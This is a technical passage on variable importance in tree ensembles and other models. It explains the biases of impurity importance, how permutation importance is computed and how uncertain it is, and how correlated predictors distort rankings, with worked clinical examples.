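Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated 120 patients and randomly assigned each one of two equally likely outcomes, independently of five predictors. One predictor was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Average impurity importance over 1,000 simulations should have been equal for all five, but it was much higher for the continuous predictor and those with many categories.

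The cause is multiple testing. For each predictor, the algorithm tries every possible split and keeps the best. A predictor with two categories has one possible split, one with four unordered categories has seven, and one with twenty has more than 500,000. A continuous measurement with 120 different values has 119. If every split had an independent 5% chance of appearing useful by chance, the two-category predictor would have a 5% chance of at least one such split and the four-category predictor a 30% chance. In practice, splits on the same predictor overlap, so the difference is smaller, but the four-category predictor still has the higher chance.

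Strobl and colleagues then made the two-category predictor informative, with an outcome rate of 30% in one category and 70% in the other. Impurity importance still did not single out this predictor, although the effect is large by clinical standards. In a clinical dataset, the same bias favours blood tests over sex or a yes-or-no diagnosis.

This bias may partly explain the arthritis ranking, since age has 36 different values. The XGBoost documentation checks the ranking with a chi-square test and treats age's statistic of 35.5 as support. However, the test has 35 degrees of freedom, so chance alone would produce a statistic of about 35 (p = 0.45). The result doesn't show that age is useless either, because the test is weak: it ignores the order of the ages.

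Knowing the direction of the bias can also make a ranking more convincing. In the heart-disease forest of Padmanabhan and colleagues, the slope of the electrocardiogram segment has three categories and chest pain type has four. Both rank high even though the forest also includes continuous measurements such as cholesterol. In the tamoxifen study, the label "White" ranked in the top two although it has only one possible cut point, so this bias cannot explain its rank.

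### Credit for noise

Impurity importance uses the same patients to choose the splits and to score them. As *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) notes, a split never increases impurity, so the score cannot be negative. If a split on a noise variable reduces impurity by chance, the variable's score rises, and no other split can lower it.

The problem is worst near the bottom of deep trees. In a group of two patients, one of whom died, almost any continuous measurement separates the two perfectly and lowers the group's impurity from 0.5 to 0. In a tree with 100 patients, that split adds 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the measurement's importance. Eight such splits add 0.08, more than lactate's first split adds.

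Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, point out an extreme case. If every predictor is noise and the tree grows until each leaf contains only one outcome, the noise predictors share the entire initial impurity, which would be 0.32 in the example. They also prove that, when the noise predictors are independent of each other and of the useful ones, their expected total credit is at most

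C × d × log(nk) / m

where n is the number of patients, k the number of predictors, d the maximum depth of the trees, m the minimum number of patients in a leaf and C a constant. Requiring larger leaves therefore reduces the problem. In their simulation with 200 observations, the scores of the noise predictors dropped sharply as the minimum leaf size rose from 1 to 50.

The scikit-learn example *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* shows both biases in real data. It trains a random forest to predict which Titanic passengers survived, after adding two columns of random values. One column has a different number for almost every passenger, and the other has only three possible values. The forest classifies 100% of the training passengers correctly and 81.4% of the held-out ones.

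Impurity importance ranks the column of random numbers among the most important predictors. The three-value column scores much lower. Both score above zero because the trees fit noise in the training data, and the column of random numbers scores higher because it has more possible cut points. The usual remedy, permutation importance on held-out data, puts both columns near zero and ranks sex and ticket class highest.

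Requiring at least 20 passengers in every leaf lowers training accuracy to 81.0% and raises held-out accuracy to 83.2%. A large gap between training and held-out accuracy therefore suggests that the importance chart, as well as the model, may be unreliable. Padmanabhan and colleagues did not hold out any patients in their heart-disease example, so readers cannot check for this gap.

### Correlated predictors

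Suppose that at the top of a tree, the best split on FEV1 would lower impurity by 0.050 and the best split on FVC by 0.048. A single tree splits on FEV1, so FEV1's score rises by the full 0.050. The two new groups differ in FVC almost as much as in FEV1, so a further split on FVC lowers impurity little. FVC may therefore score near zero although it could have split the patients almost as well, an effect known as masking. In another sample of patients, FVC might give the better split and mask FEV1.

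A forest splits on both FEV1 and FVC, so the importance is divided between them. With ten predictors and three tried at each split, FEV1 is available at the first split in 30% of trees, and FVC is available without FEV1 in another 23%. If a lung measurement is always the best choice when available, and FEV1 always gives a better split than FVC, then FVC gets about 44% of the first splits on lung function. As with ridge regression, a redundant predictor's bar is nearly as long as that of the predictor it duplicates.

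Boosting behaves more like a single tree, because once the model has used FEV1, FVC adds little. According to the XGBoost documentation, boosting should in theory give all the importance to one of two identical predictors, while a forest gives about half to each, but this does not always happen in practice. The forest and the boosted trees in the Bucharest sepsis study could therefore rank the eosinophil percentage and count differently even if both models had learned the same thing from them.

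Impurity importance can rank noise above real predictors when many predictors are correlated. In *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2023) simulated 250 observations of 100 predictors. Fifty predictors were correlated with each other, and only six of those influenced the outcome. The other fifty were independent noise. When the six explained only 10% of the variation in the outcome and the correlation was high, impurity importance ranked the independent noise above them on average. The trees divided their splits among the correlated predictors, which lowered the importance of each one, while the noise predictors had no near-duplicates.

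Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, report that tree building prefers correlated predictors. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding above. A redundant predictor such as FVC gets more splits than its added value justifies because it stands in for FEV1, but a predictor with dozens of stand-ins can lose most of its splits to them.

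### Corrections

Strobl and colleagues' 2007 paper recommends growing a conditional inference forest, which tests each predictor's association with the outcome and splits on the one with the smallest p-value. Because the test accounts for the number of categories, having more categories gives a predictor no advantage. The paper also recommends drawing 63.2% of the patients without replacement for each tree. The usual resampling with replacement includes some patients two or three times, which exaggerates chance associations, especially for predictors with many categories.

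In the simulations with one informative two-category predictor, permutation importance ranked that predictor first more often in conditional inference forests than in ordinary forests. When the outcome rates in the two categories were 40% and 60%, the predictor ranked first in 73% of simulations with the conditional inference forest and 41% with the ordinary forest. When the rates were 30% and 70%, the figures were 99% and 93%. The conditional inference forest also misclassified fewer patients in the 30% and 70% simulations (34% instead of 40%), so biased splitting can reduce a model's accuracy as well as distort its importance scores.

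Li and colleagues keep the ordinary forest but score each tree on its out-of-bag patients, the roughly 37% left out of its resample. They rewrite impurity importance in terms of how each split changes the predicted risk. Recomputing the impurity drops on the out-of-bag patients would not work, because those drops cannot be negative either.

In the lactate example, the first split raises the prediction for high-lactate patients from 20% to 50%, a change of +0.30, and lowers it for the rest by 0.129. Multiplying each patient's change by their outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival) and averaging gives (15 × 0.30 − 5 × 0.129)/100 = 0.0386. This is half of 0.077, the split's decrease in Gini impurity, because Gini impurity is twice the variance of an outcome coded 0 or 1. MDI-oob takes the same average over out-of-bag patients. A split on noise moves these patients' predictions up or down regardless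 of whether they died, so its contributions tend to cancel.

In *The revival of the Gini importance?*, Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) offer a faster correction. It builds on the idea of using uninformative predictors to estimate how much importance a predictor would score even if it were uninformative. They show that the correction removes the bias towards predictors with many categories and takes almost no longer to compute than the ordinary score.

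Li and colleagues compared these corrections on a deliberately hard task with 1,000 observations and 50 predictors. Only five predictors were relevant, and all five had few possible values. They also tested the corrections on real measurements from the fruit-fly genome with simulated outcomes. In this comparison, the AUC is the probability that a relevant predictor gets a higher importance score than a noise predictor.

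| Measure | Simulated data, deep trees | Simulated data, at least 100 per leaf | Genome data, deep trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Impurity drops recomputed out of bag | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Nembrini and colleagues' correction | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| MDI-oob | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

With deep trees, ordinary impurity importance did far worse than guessing on the simulated data. Using larger leaves corrected much of the problem without any new method. No correction could make up for a lack of signal. When the simulated outcome was numeric and almost entirely noise, MDI-oob scored 0.52 with deep trees. The tests also provide little evidence about correlated predictors such as FEV1 and FVC, because the simulated predictors were independent and the researchers shuffled the noise predictors in the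 genome data to break their links with the relevant ones.

Agarwal and colleagues' correction, MDI+, starts from a proof that impurity importance is a regression R², the share of variation in the outcome that a regression explains. They turn each split into a variable with one value for patients sent left, another for those sent right, and 0 for those who never reach the split. A linear regression on all these variables reproduces the tree's predictions exactly. A regression on lactate's two splits alone has an R² of 27%, which is lactate's importance divided by the initial impurity (0.086/0.32). The R² for age's split is 14%, and the R² for the whole tree is their sum, 41%.

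This explains both biases, because R² on training data never falls when a regression gains another variable, even a useless one, and a predictor with more splits contributes more variables. MDI+ therefore uses a penalised regression and predicts each patient's outcome with coefficients estimated without that patient. It also includes the original predictor alongside its splits to capture smooth trends, and lets the analyst replace R² with another score, such as log loss.

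In the simulation with fifty correlated predictors, MDI+ and MDI-oob ranked the six informative ones highest on average at every level of correlation. Another simulation had one informative yes-or-no predictor and four noise predictors with more possible values. Ordinary impurity importance was the only measure tested that failed to identify the informative predictor.

MDI+ was also more stable on real data. The researchers predicted the response of 472 cancer cell lines to 24 drugs from the activity of 5,000 genes, using 32 random splits into training and test data. Across these splits, fewer different genes appeared in the MDI+ top ten than in any other method's for 22 of the drugs. MDI-oob was much less stable because it scores each tree on only about a third of the data. *Local MDI+* (2025) extends the approach to individual predictions.

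MDI+ does not fully separate training from scoring, since data from a patient left out of the regression may still have influenced the tree's splits. The penalised regressions also form a new model, which predicted better than the original forest for 23 of the 24 drugs. If a hospital uses the original forest, an MDI+ chart describes a related model rather than the one that produces its patients' risk estimates.

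## Permutation importance: how it is computed and what it measures

Permutation importance requires only a fitted model and a set of patients with known outcomes, whereas coefficients require a regression equation and impurity importance requires a tree.

### The algorithm

The procedure in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* has five steps:

1. Compute the model's loss on a set of patients.
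2. Shuffle one predictor's values among the patients, leaving their outcomes and other predictors in place.
3. Run the altered data through the same model, without retraining it, and compute the loss again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times and average the new losses.
5. Restore the original values and move on to the next predictor.

The importance of a predictor is

average loss after shuffling − loss before shuffling

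For scores where higher is better, such as the AUC, a predictor's importance is the model's original score minus its score after the predictor's values are shuffled. Shuffling preserves the predictor's distribution but breaks its association with the outcome.

Suppose a model gives every patient a baseline 10% risk of death, then adds 40 percentage points for high lactate and 20 for age over 70. The table shows its predictions for six patients before and after shuffling their lactate values once.

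| Patient | Lactate | Over 70 | Outcome | Risk | Squared error | Shuffled lactate | New risk | New squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | yes | died | 70% | 0.09 | low | 30% | 0.49 |
| 2 | high | no | died | 50% | 0.25 | high | 50% | 0.25 |
| 3 | high | no | survived | 50% | 0.25 | low | 10% | 0.01 |
| 4 | low | yes | survived | 30% | 0.09 | low | 30% | 0.09 |
| 5 | low | no | survived | 10% | 0.01 | high | 50% | 0.25 |
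| 6 | low | no | survived | 10% | 0.01 | high | 50% | 0.25 |

The average squared error, or Brier score, rises from 0.117 to 0.223, so lactate's importance in this shuffle is 0.107. Other shuffles give values from 0 to 0.267. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the importance is 0.133 for lactate and 0.022 for age.

A shuffle can also improve the predictions by chance. If it assigns the two "over 70" labels to patients 1 and 2, who both died, the Brier score falls to 0.077 and age gets an importance of −0.04. Small negative values are therefore normal for predictors that contribute little.

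### From forests to any model

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced permutation importance. Breiman shuffled the predictor's values among each tree's out-of-bag patients, so each tree was tested only on patients it had not trained on. The original loss was the misclassification rate. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and Cutler withdrew that choice in 2003 because the rate was too volatile with many variables. They recommended the margin instead, which is the predicted probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes.

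The usual version for random forests computes the rise in loss separately for each tree and then averages these values. *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018) shows that this applies the general algorithm to each tree as a separate model. A model-agnostic version instead shuffles the input to the whole forest and computes the rise in the forest's loss. The two versions can give different numbers for the same forest because averaging the trees' predictions cancels some of the individual trees' errors.

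In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici define the model-agnostic version formally and call it model reliance. They express it as a ratio:

model reliance = expected loss with the predictor switched / expected loss with the original data

"Switched" means each patient's value comes from another, randomly chosen patient. A ratio of 1 means the model's accuracy does not depend on the predictor, and a ratio of 2 means switching doubles the loss. Ratios below 1 are possible if, for example, a model treats a harmful exposure as protective. In that case, a model that ignores the exposure would usually do at least as well.

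To estimate the numerator, Fisher and colleagues give each patient every other patient's value in turn and average all n(n − 1) losses. For the six patients, switching lactate values this way gives a Brier score of 0.277, so the ratio is 2.37 and the difference is 0.160. The ratio for age is 1.23. The difference for lactate is larger than the 0.133 from ordinary shuffling because a shuffle gives a patient their own value back one time in six. With 1,000 patients, the discrepancy is only 0.1%.

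The ratio and the difference always rank the predictors of one model in the same order, but they can disagree when predictors are compared across models. A rise of 0.02 in the Brier score gives a ratio of 1.2 if the score was 0.10 before permutation, and 1.1 if it was 0.20.

### Linear regression

For a linear regression fitted by least squares, Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove that the expected importance under squared error is

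2 × bⱼ² × variance of xⱼ

where bⱼ is the coefficient of predictor xⱼ. The proof is short. Let e be a patient's outcome minus the prediction. Replacing xⱼ with another patient's value, xⱼ′, changes the error to e + bⱼ(xⱼ − xⱼ′), and its square is

e² + 2e × bⱼ(xⱼ − xⱼ′) + bⱼ²(xⱼ − xⱼ′)²

The first term is the loss before shuffling, so it cancels in the subtraction. The second term averages to zero because least squares makes the errors uncorrelated with every predictor and the shuffled values are unrelated to the errors. In the third term, the average squared difference between two random draws of xⱼ is twice the variance of xⱼ.

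In the earlier walking-distance example, FEV1 had a standardised coefficient of 0.50 and FVC had zero, so their importances are 0.50 and 0. Because the formula squares the coefficient, doubling the standardised coefficient quadruples the importance. The formula is exact for the training data and approximate for new patients. It also depends on fitting the model by least squares, because ridge regression leaves the errors correlated with the predictors. With the ridge penalty used in that example, the importance is three times the squared coefficient.

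Removing a predictor that is uncorrelated with the others and refitting the regression raises the average squared error by bⱼ² times the predictor's variance. Shuffling the predictor instead raises the error by twice as much, because the model still applies the full coefficient, but to the wrong patient's value, which adds noise on top of the lost information.

With uncorrelated predictors, the importances in a linear regression therefore add up to twice the variance that the model explains. In an example from the scikit-learn guide, a regression predicts the progression of diabetes with an R² of 0.356 on held-out patients. The four highest importances, also measured in R², are 0.204, 0.176, 0.088 and 0.056, which add up to 0.524. They therefore cannot be shares of the model's performance.

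### Logistic regression

Logistic models scored by log loss follow a related formula. For a patient with log-odds L and outcome y (1 for death, 0 for survival), the log loss is

log(1 + e^L) − y × L

If a predictor is independent of all the others, shuffling it leaves the distribution of L unchanged, so the average of the first term stays the same. Only the second term changes, and the importance works out as bⱼ times the covariance between xⱼ and the outcome. When the coefficients are small, this is approximately

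p(1 − p) × bⱼ² × variance of xⱼ

where p is the average risk. This is twice the rise in log loss that underlies Harrell's chi-square for an uncorrelated predictor, so shuffling again costs about twice as much as removal.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), a predictor with the same coefficient has lower importance in a population where the outcome is rarer. The approximation becomes inaccurate for large coefficients, because a given change in log-odds then has very different effects on the risks of different patients. It also fails when predictors are correlated, since shuffling then changes the distribution of L.

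Permutation importance under the AUC can't be calculated from a predictor's coefficient alone, because it also depends on how well the other predictors separate the patients. Suppose the outcome is very rare and FEV1 has a coefficient of −0.8 per standard deviation. Shuffling FEV1 lowers the AUC by 0.21 if it is the only predictor, but by only about 0.03 if the model also contains an independent predictor with a coefficient of 2. Under log loss, FEV1's importance divided by the event rate would be almost the same in both models.

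### The performance score and rare outcomes

The choice of score can determine whether a useful predictor appears to matter at all. The table shows how shuffling FEV1, the model's only predictor, changes four scores in two populations. In both, the coefficient for FEV1 is −0.8 per standard deviation and the predicted risks are correct, but the intercept differs.

| Score | Half of patients die | 2% of patients die |
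|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a 50% cut-off | 65% → 50% | 98% → 98% |
| AUC | 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.71 → 0.50 |
| Log loss | 0.63 → 0.77 | 0.092 → 0.104 |
| Brier score | 0.219 → 0.281 | 0.0192 → 0.0198 |

When 2% of patients die, almost nobody has a predicted risk above 50%. The model predicts survival for everyone and is right 98% of the time, whatever FEV1 values it receives. FEV1 therefore has no importance when measured by accuracy, although all the model's information comes from it.

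The AUC hardly depends on the event rate. In the second population, the importance is about 11 times smaller under log loss and about 100 times smaller under the Brier score. Smaller values alone do not change how predictors rank, but the two scores also weight patients differently. Suppose the model predicts 20% for a patient whose true risk is 40%, and 0.5% for a patient whose true risk is 1%. The first error adds 1,600 times as much to the expected Brier score as the second, but only about 50 times as much to the expected log loss. When outcomes are rare, the Brier score therefore gives more weight to predictors that identify a few patients at very high risk.

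The AUC is a reasonable choice if clinicians will use the model only to rank patients, for example to decide whom to see first. If they will act on the probability itself, log loss or the Brier score is more relevant, because the AUC does not measure whether the probabilities are correct. Software can compute several scores from the same shuffles with little extra computation. In the diabetes example, R² and mean squared error necessarily give the same ranking, since one is a rescaled version of the other. With percentage error, the top three predictors stay in the same order, but sex no longer meets the example's rule that the average importance must exceed two standard deviations.

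Survival models need a score that covers the whole follow-up period. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) uses the Brier score integrated over time, calculated separately for each cause of death. A predictor that matters only in the first few months after surgery could rank low on this score because the later months dilute its effect.

### An AUC-based measure for forests

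Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013), in *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests*, studied forests trained on rare outcomes. A tree trained on data with few deaths predicts survival for nearly everyone. Shuffling a useful predictor rarely changes the predictions for survivors, because the tree predicts death only for an unusual combination of values, which seldom arises by chance. Shuffling can turn the few correct predictions of death into errors, but too few patients died for this to change the overall error rate much.

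Their measure replaces each tree's rise in error rate with its fall in AUC:

importance = average over trees of (AUC before shuffling − AUC after shuffling)

It uses the predicted probabilities from each tree and skips trees whose out-of-bag patients all have the same outcome.

The researchers tested both measures on simulated data with 65 continuous predictors. Fifteen differed between the two outcome groups by 0.5, 0.75 or 1 standard deviation, and the other fifty were noise. The rarer outcome made up between 1% and 50% of the sample, and the researchers simulated 100 datasets for each combination of event rate and sample size. They compared the measures by how often an informative predictor ranked above a noise predictor.

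With balanced outcomes, the two measures did equally well. With 500 observations and a 1% event rate, the error-based measure did no better than chance, while the AUC-based measure could still distinguish informative predictors from noise with only five events. Rare outcomes had less effect in larger samples, and with 1,000 observations, an event rate of 10% hardly affected either measure. Strong predictors were easier to find, and both measures identified nearly all of them with 100 observations and a 20% event rate.

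A test on real genetic data gave similar results. Janitza and colleagues took 43 predictors of whether a plant cell edits a particular site in its RNA and added a shuffled copy of each as noise. The AUC-based measure's advantage was largest at event rates between 5% and 15%.

The simulations kept the total sample size fixed, so a lower event rate also meant fewer events, which partly explains why both measures got worse. Changing the score does not improve the trees, so if the forest learned little about the patients who died, any measure will have little to detect.

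### Training data or held-out data

Permutation importance computed on the training data partly reflects patterns the model memorised. In the Titanic forest described earlier, some of the memorised splits use the column of random numbers. Shuffling that column among the training passengers therefore worsens the forest's predictions and makes the column look useful, although its importance on held-out passengers was near zero.

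Ewald and colleagues therefore recommend always using independent test data, with cross-validation or the bootstrap when there are too few patients to set some aside. Fisher and colleagues are less strict. They prove that one bound on the estimation error holds for every model in a sufficiently restricted class, so with enough data, researchers can train a model and measure its reliance on the same patients. This makes using the training data defensible for a logistic regression with ten predictors and thousands of deaths, but not for a forest of deep trees.

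Comparing importance on the training data and on held-out data can be informative, since a predictor that is important only on the training data may be causing the model to overfit. Even on held-out data, importance depends on the quality of the model. The scikit-learn guide warns that a predictor with low importance in a bad model could be very important in a good one, so a paper should report the model's held-out performance before its importance chart.

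### Direction, shape and interactions

Permutation importance does not show the direction or shape of an effect. The linear formula squares the coefficient, so coefficients of −0.8 and 0.8 give the same score. Body temperature might rank high because fever, low temperature, or both are dangerous. A partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction as one predictor changes, can help show both direction and shape, although, like permutation importance, it evaluates the model at artificial combinations of values.

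Interactions also complicate the scores. In model A of the earlier fever and cough example, only patients with both symptoms get a score above 0. Fever alone accounts for 400 of the 1,200 units of variance, cough alone for 400, and their interaction for the remaining 400.

Shuffling either fever or cough destroys that symptom's separate contribution and the interaction between the two, a total of 800. Halving the raw importances removes the factor of 2, but the two still add up to 1,600 because each includes the interaction. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) connects this to the total index from the literature on computer simulations. For independent predictors, a predictor's total index is the expected variance that remains when all the other predictors are fixed, so it includes every interaction that involves that predictor.

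A predictor that is useless by itself can have a high permutation importance. Ewald and colleagues give an extreme example, in which the outcome occurs when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no predictors is present. If each is present in half the patients, neither is associated with the outcome on its own. A perfect model has an accuracy of 100%, and shuffling either predictor lowers it to 50%. Each predictor therefore has an importance of 50 percentage points, although the whole model is only 50 points more accurate than chance.

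### Uncertainty in the scores

The figure after a "±" sign often describes only the variation between shuffles. In the diabetes example, the most important predictor, a blood measurement called s5, has an importance of 0.204 ± 0.050, and body mass index has 0.176 ± 0.048. The figures after the "±" signs are standard deviations over 30 shuffles of the same patients in the same model. The standard error of each average importance is about 0.009, so s5 probably ranks above body mass index for this model and these patients. These figures do not measure how the ranking would change with other patients.

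More shuffles reduce the uncertainty from random shuffling, but not the uncertainty from the limited number of held-out patients. Suppose shuffling a predictor raises the log loss of 400 patients by 0.020 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between patients. The standard error is 0.20/√400 = 0.010, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.04, even with a million shuffles. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) found that the choice of patients contributed more variance than the shuffling.

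This simple calculation does not apply to the AUC, which is not an average over individual patients, but the bootstrap can provide an interval. The width of that interval depends mostly on the number of deaths. If 20 of 1,000 held-out patients died, an AUC of 0.71 has a standard error of about 0.07 before any shuffling.

A third source of uncertainty is the training sample, since different patients would have produced a different model. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) distinguishes a predictor's importance in one fixed model from its average importance across the models that the same training procedure would produce. The first is relevant to a hospital that already uses a particular model, and the second to a researcher asking whether the predictor would matter again in a new study of the same population.

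Estimating the second requires retraining the model on several random splits of the data. The training sets overlap, so the results are not independent and the usual standard error is too small. The *xplainfi* package offers a correction by Nadeau and Bengio, which replaces the variance factor 1/k for k splits with 1/k plus the ratio of test patients to training patients. With ten splits and one test patient for every four training patients, the factor rises from 0.10 to 0.35, which makes the standard error 1.9 times as large.

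### A breast-cancer example

*Copula Based Fusion of Clinical and Genomic Machine Learning Risk Scores* (Aich, Hewage and Murshed, 2025) handles these points more carefully than most clinical papers. Aich and colleagues studied 1,363 women with breast cancer, 325 of whom died of it within five years. They trained separate models on clinical data and on the activity of 489 genes. Random forests did best on both, with AUCs of 0.783 for the clinical data and 0.721 for the gene data.

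For each predictor, one study divided the patients into five groups, trained the model on four of them, and shuffled the predictor's values five times in the fifth. Repeating this with each group held out in turn gave 25 estimates of the fall in AUC. The study called a predictor stable if at least 80% of its estimates were positive and their 2.5th percentile was above zero.

| Clinical predictor | Average fall in AUC | 2.5th to 97.5th percentile | Positive estimates | Stable |
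|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nottingham Prognostic Index | 0.020 | −0.002 to 0.037 | 92% | no |
| Tumour size | 0.016 | −0.003 to 0.034 | 88% | no |
| Age at diagnosis | 0.013 | 0.002 to 0.025 | 96% | yes |
| Positive lymph nodes | 0.012 | −0.002 to 0.021 | 92% | no |

Age was the only stable clinical predictor, although the Nottingham Prognostic Index, a standard score for breast cancer, had an average importance about 50% higher. Importance was above zero in 24 of 25 estimates for age (96%) and 23 of 25 for the index (92%), so the difference in stability is less firm than the labels suggest. The index also combines tumour size, lymph-node status and tumour grade, which the model includes separately, so shuffling the index removes only part of that information.

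As Aich and colleagues point out, the percentile ranges are not confidence intervals, because the 25 estimates are not independent. The estimates come from only five trained models, and any two of these share most of their training patients. The ranges also combine variation between shuffles with variation between groups of patients. Reporting the five group averages separately would have shown how much of the variation came from each source.

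None of the 489 genes met the stability rule. Shuffling MAPT, the highest-ranked gene, lowered the AUC by only 0.004 on average. The average falls for the top twenty genes add up to 0.023, although the gene model's AUC is 0.22 above chance. The sum is small because many genes carry overlapping information, which remains available from the others when one gene is shuffled. The researchers treat the gene ranking as exploratory.

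## What correlated predictors do to permutation importance

The low scores of the overlapping genes in the breast-cancer study suggest that correlation lowers permutation importance. Yet Hooker and Mentch cite simulations in which forests gave correlated predictors too much importance, and they found the same in their own simulation. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) reviewed the earlier work in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* and found no consensus on the effect. Both findings are correct. They differ because the researchers hold different quantities constant while they raise the correlation.

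### Lower importance when the association is fixed

Gregorutti and colleagues consider p standardised, normally distributed predictors of a numeric outcome. Every pair of predictors has the same correlation c, and every predictor has the same covariance t with the outcome. The best model is then linear, and by symmetry all its coefficients have the same value b. A predictor's covariance with the outcome is b from its own effect plus b × c from each of the other p − 1 predictors, so

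t = b × (1 − c + pc)

Permutation importance in a linear model is twice the squared standardised coefficient, which gives

importance = 2 × (t / (1 − c + pc))²

The table applies this formula with t = 0.9.

| Number of predictors | Correlation | Coefficient of each | Importance of each | Variance explained by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
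| 5 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.077 | 0.88 |

The first row requires an outcome variance of at least 1.62, which is possible because t is a covariance and can exceed the corresponding correlation.

One of these predictors by itself would explain 0.81 units of variance and have an importance of 1.62. Five near-copies together explain slightly more variance, but each has only about a twentieth of that importance. Their scores add up to 0.38, so summing them doesn't recover the importance of the group. If p perfect copies share the weight equally, each has 1/p of the original coefficient and 1/p² of the original importance. A set of blood tests that all measure kidney function could therefore rank near the bottom of an importance chart even if kidney function were the best predictor of death.

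Correlation can also reverse a ranking. In one of the paper's examples, two predictors with a correlation of 0.9 each have a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome, and four independent predictors each have a covariance of 0.6. The formula gives each correlated predictor an importance of 0.27 and each independent predictor 0.72. If the analyst removes one of the correlated predictors and refits the model, the other's importance rises to 0.98 and it ranks first. Gregorutti and colleagues therefore recommend recomputing the scores after each removal when using them to choose predictors.

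Negative correlation instead raises importance. At c = −0.5, two predictors with t = 0.9 each have an importance of 6.48. They tend to cancel each other out, so each needs a larger coefficient to produce the same covariance with the outcome. The same happens when two positively correlated predictors have opposite associations with the outcome, because reversing the scale of one makes their correlation negative.

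Gregorutti and colleagues tested the formula on random forests trained on simulated data. They set t to 0.7 and varied the correlation between two predictors, then varied the number of correlated predictors from 2 to 62. In both cases, average importance fell as the formula predicted. They could not derive a similar formula for classification error, so the exact numbers do not apply to a model that predicts death or survival.

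### An accurate model with no important predictor

scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* uses real data to train a forest of 100 trees to distinguish malignant from benign breast tumours. The predictors describe cell nuclei and include their radius, perimeter and area, which nearly duplicate one another. The forest classifies 97% of held-out tumours correctly. Yet shuffling any one predictor lowers accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points on the training data, and the changes appear to be due to chance on held-out data.

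The two results are compatible, although the documentation describes them as a contradiction. As with the genes, the forest stays accurate if it loses any one predictor, but not if it loses them all. When the developers group the predictors by correlation and train a new forest on one from each group, accuracy is still 97%.

The choice of score probably contributes too. If 95 of 100 trees classify a tumour as malignant and shuffling the radius changes 20 of those votes, the forest still classifies it as malignant, so accuracy doesn't change, although log loss does. A chart based on accuracy can therefore make redundant predictors look even less important than one based on a score that uses the predicted probabilities.

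### Higher importance when the coefficient is fixed

Hooker and Mentch instead fixed the coefficients. They simulated 2,000 observations of ten predictors, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and calculated the outcome as a weighted sum of the predictors plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two predictors with a coefficient of 1 had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9, and the others were independent.

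The table's importance column shows the result of applying the linear formula to the true coefficients. The last column shows how much the outcome rises per unit of a predictor when that predictor is the only one in the regression and the pair's correlation is 0.9.

| Predictors | True coefficient | True permutation importance | Slope when used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated pair | 1 | 0.167 | about 1.9 |
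| Three independent predictors | 1 | 0.167 | 1 |
| Predictor 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictor 7 | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.5 |
| Predictor 8 | 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.8 |
| Predictor 9 | 1.2 | 0.240 | 1.2 |
| Predictor 10 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 1.5 |

They fitted a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression to each simulated dataset, ranked the predictors by permutation importance on the training data, and averaged the ranks over 50 datasets. When all the predictors were independent, the rankings from all three models matched the true order. When the pair had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the neural network ranked the pair above the three independent predictors with the same coefficient, and often above predictor 9. The linear regression's ranking still matched the true order. Scoring the forest on out-of-bag observations did not solve the problem.

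In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the correlated pair's coefficients to 0.8, so that the pair should have ranked below the three predictors with a coefficient of 1. They varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the sample size from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, even a weak correlation moved the pair above the other three. Larger samples corrected this error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

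Other researchers have reproduced the result for forests. *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, a teaching chapter by Altmann, uses four predictors with equal coefficients and varies the correlation between two of them from 0 to 0.99. Above a correlation of 0.5, the forest gives the correlated pair an average rank of about 1.5 and the other two about 3.5, when all four should average 2.5. A support vector machine shows the same effect more weakly, and a linear model shows no consistent preference.

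The finding that models overrate correlated predictors is less certain for neural networks, where it seems to depend on how the network is built and trained. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* repeated the ten-predictor simulation with different software. The correlated pair's importance rose in the forest, but in the neural network it stayed close to its value without the correlation. The network's R² on new data was about 0.99, compared with 0.85 for the forest.

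### Why the two findings are compatible

Suppose FEV1 and FVC are standardised, have equal coefficients and predict a numeric outcome such as walking distance. There are two ways to raise their correlation from 0 to 0.9.

| Held fixed | Coefficient of each | Covariance with outcome | Importance under the true formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance with outcome | 0.90 → 0.47 | 0.90 | 1.62 → 0.45 |
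| Coefficient | 0.90 | 0.90 → 1.71 | 1.62 |

If each predictor's covariance with the outcome is held fixed, the coefficients must shrink as the two predictors become more correlated, because they share the same association with the outcome. Importance therefore falls even in a perfect model. If the coefficients are held fixed instead, the true importance does not change. The increase that Hooker and Mentch found is an error in the fitted models, measured against the true formula.

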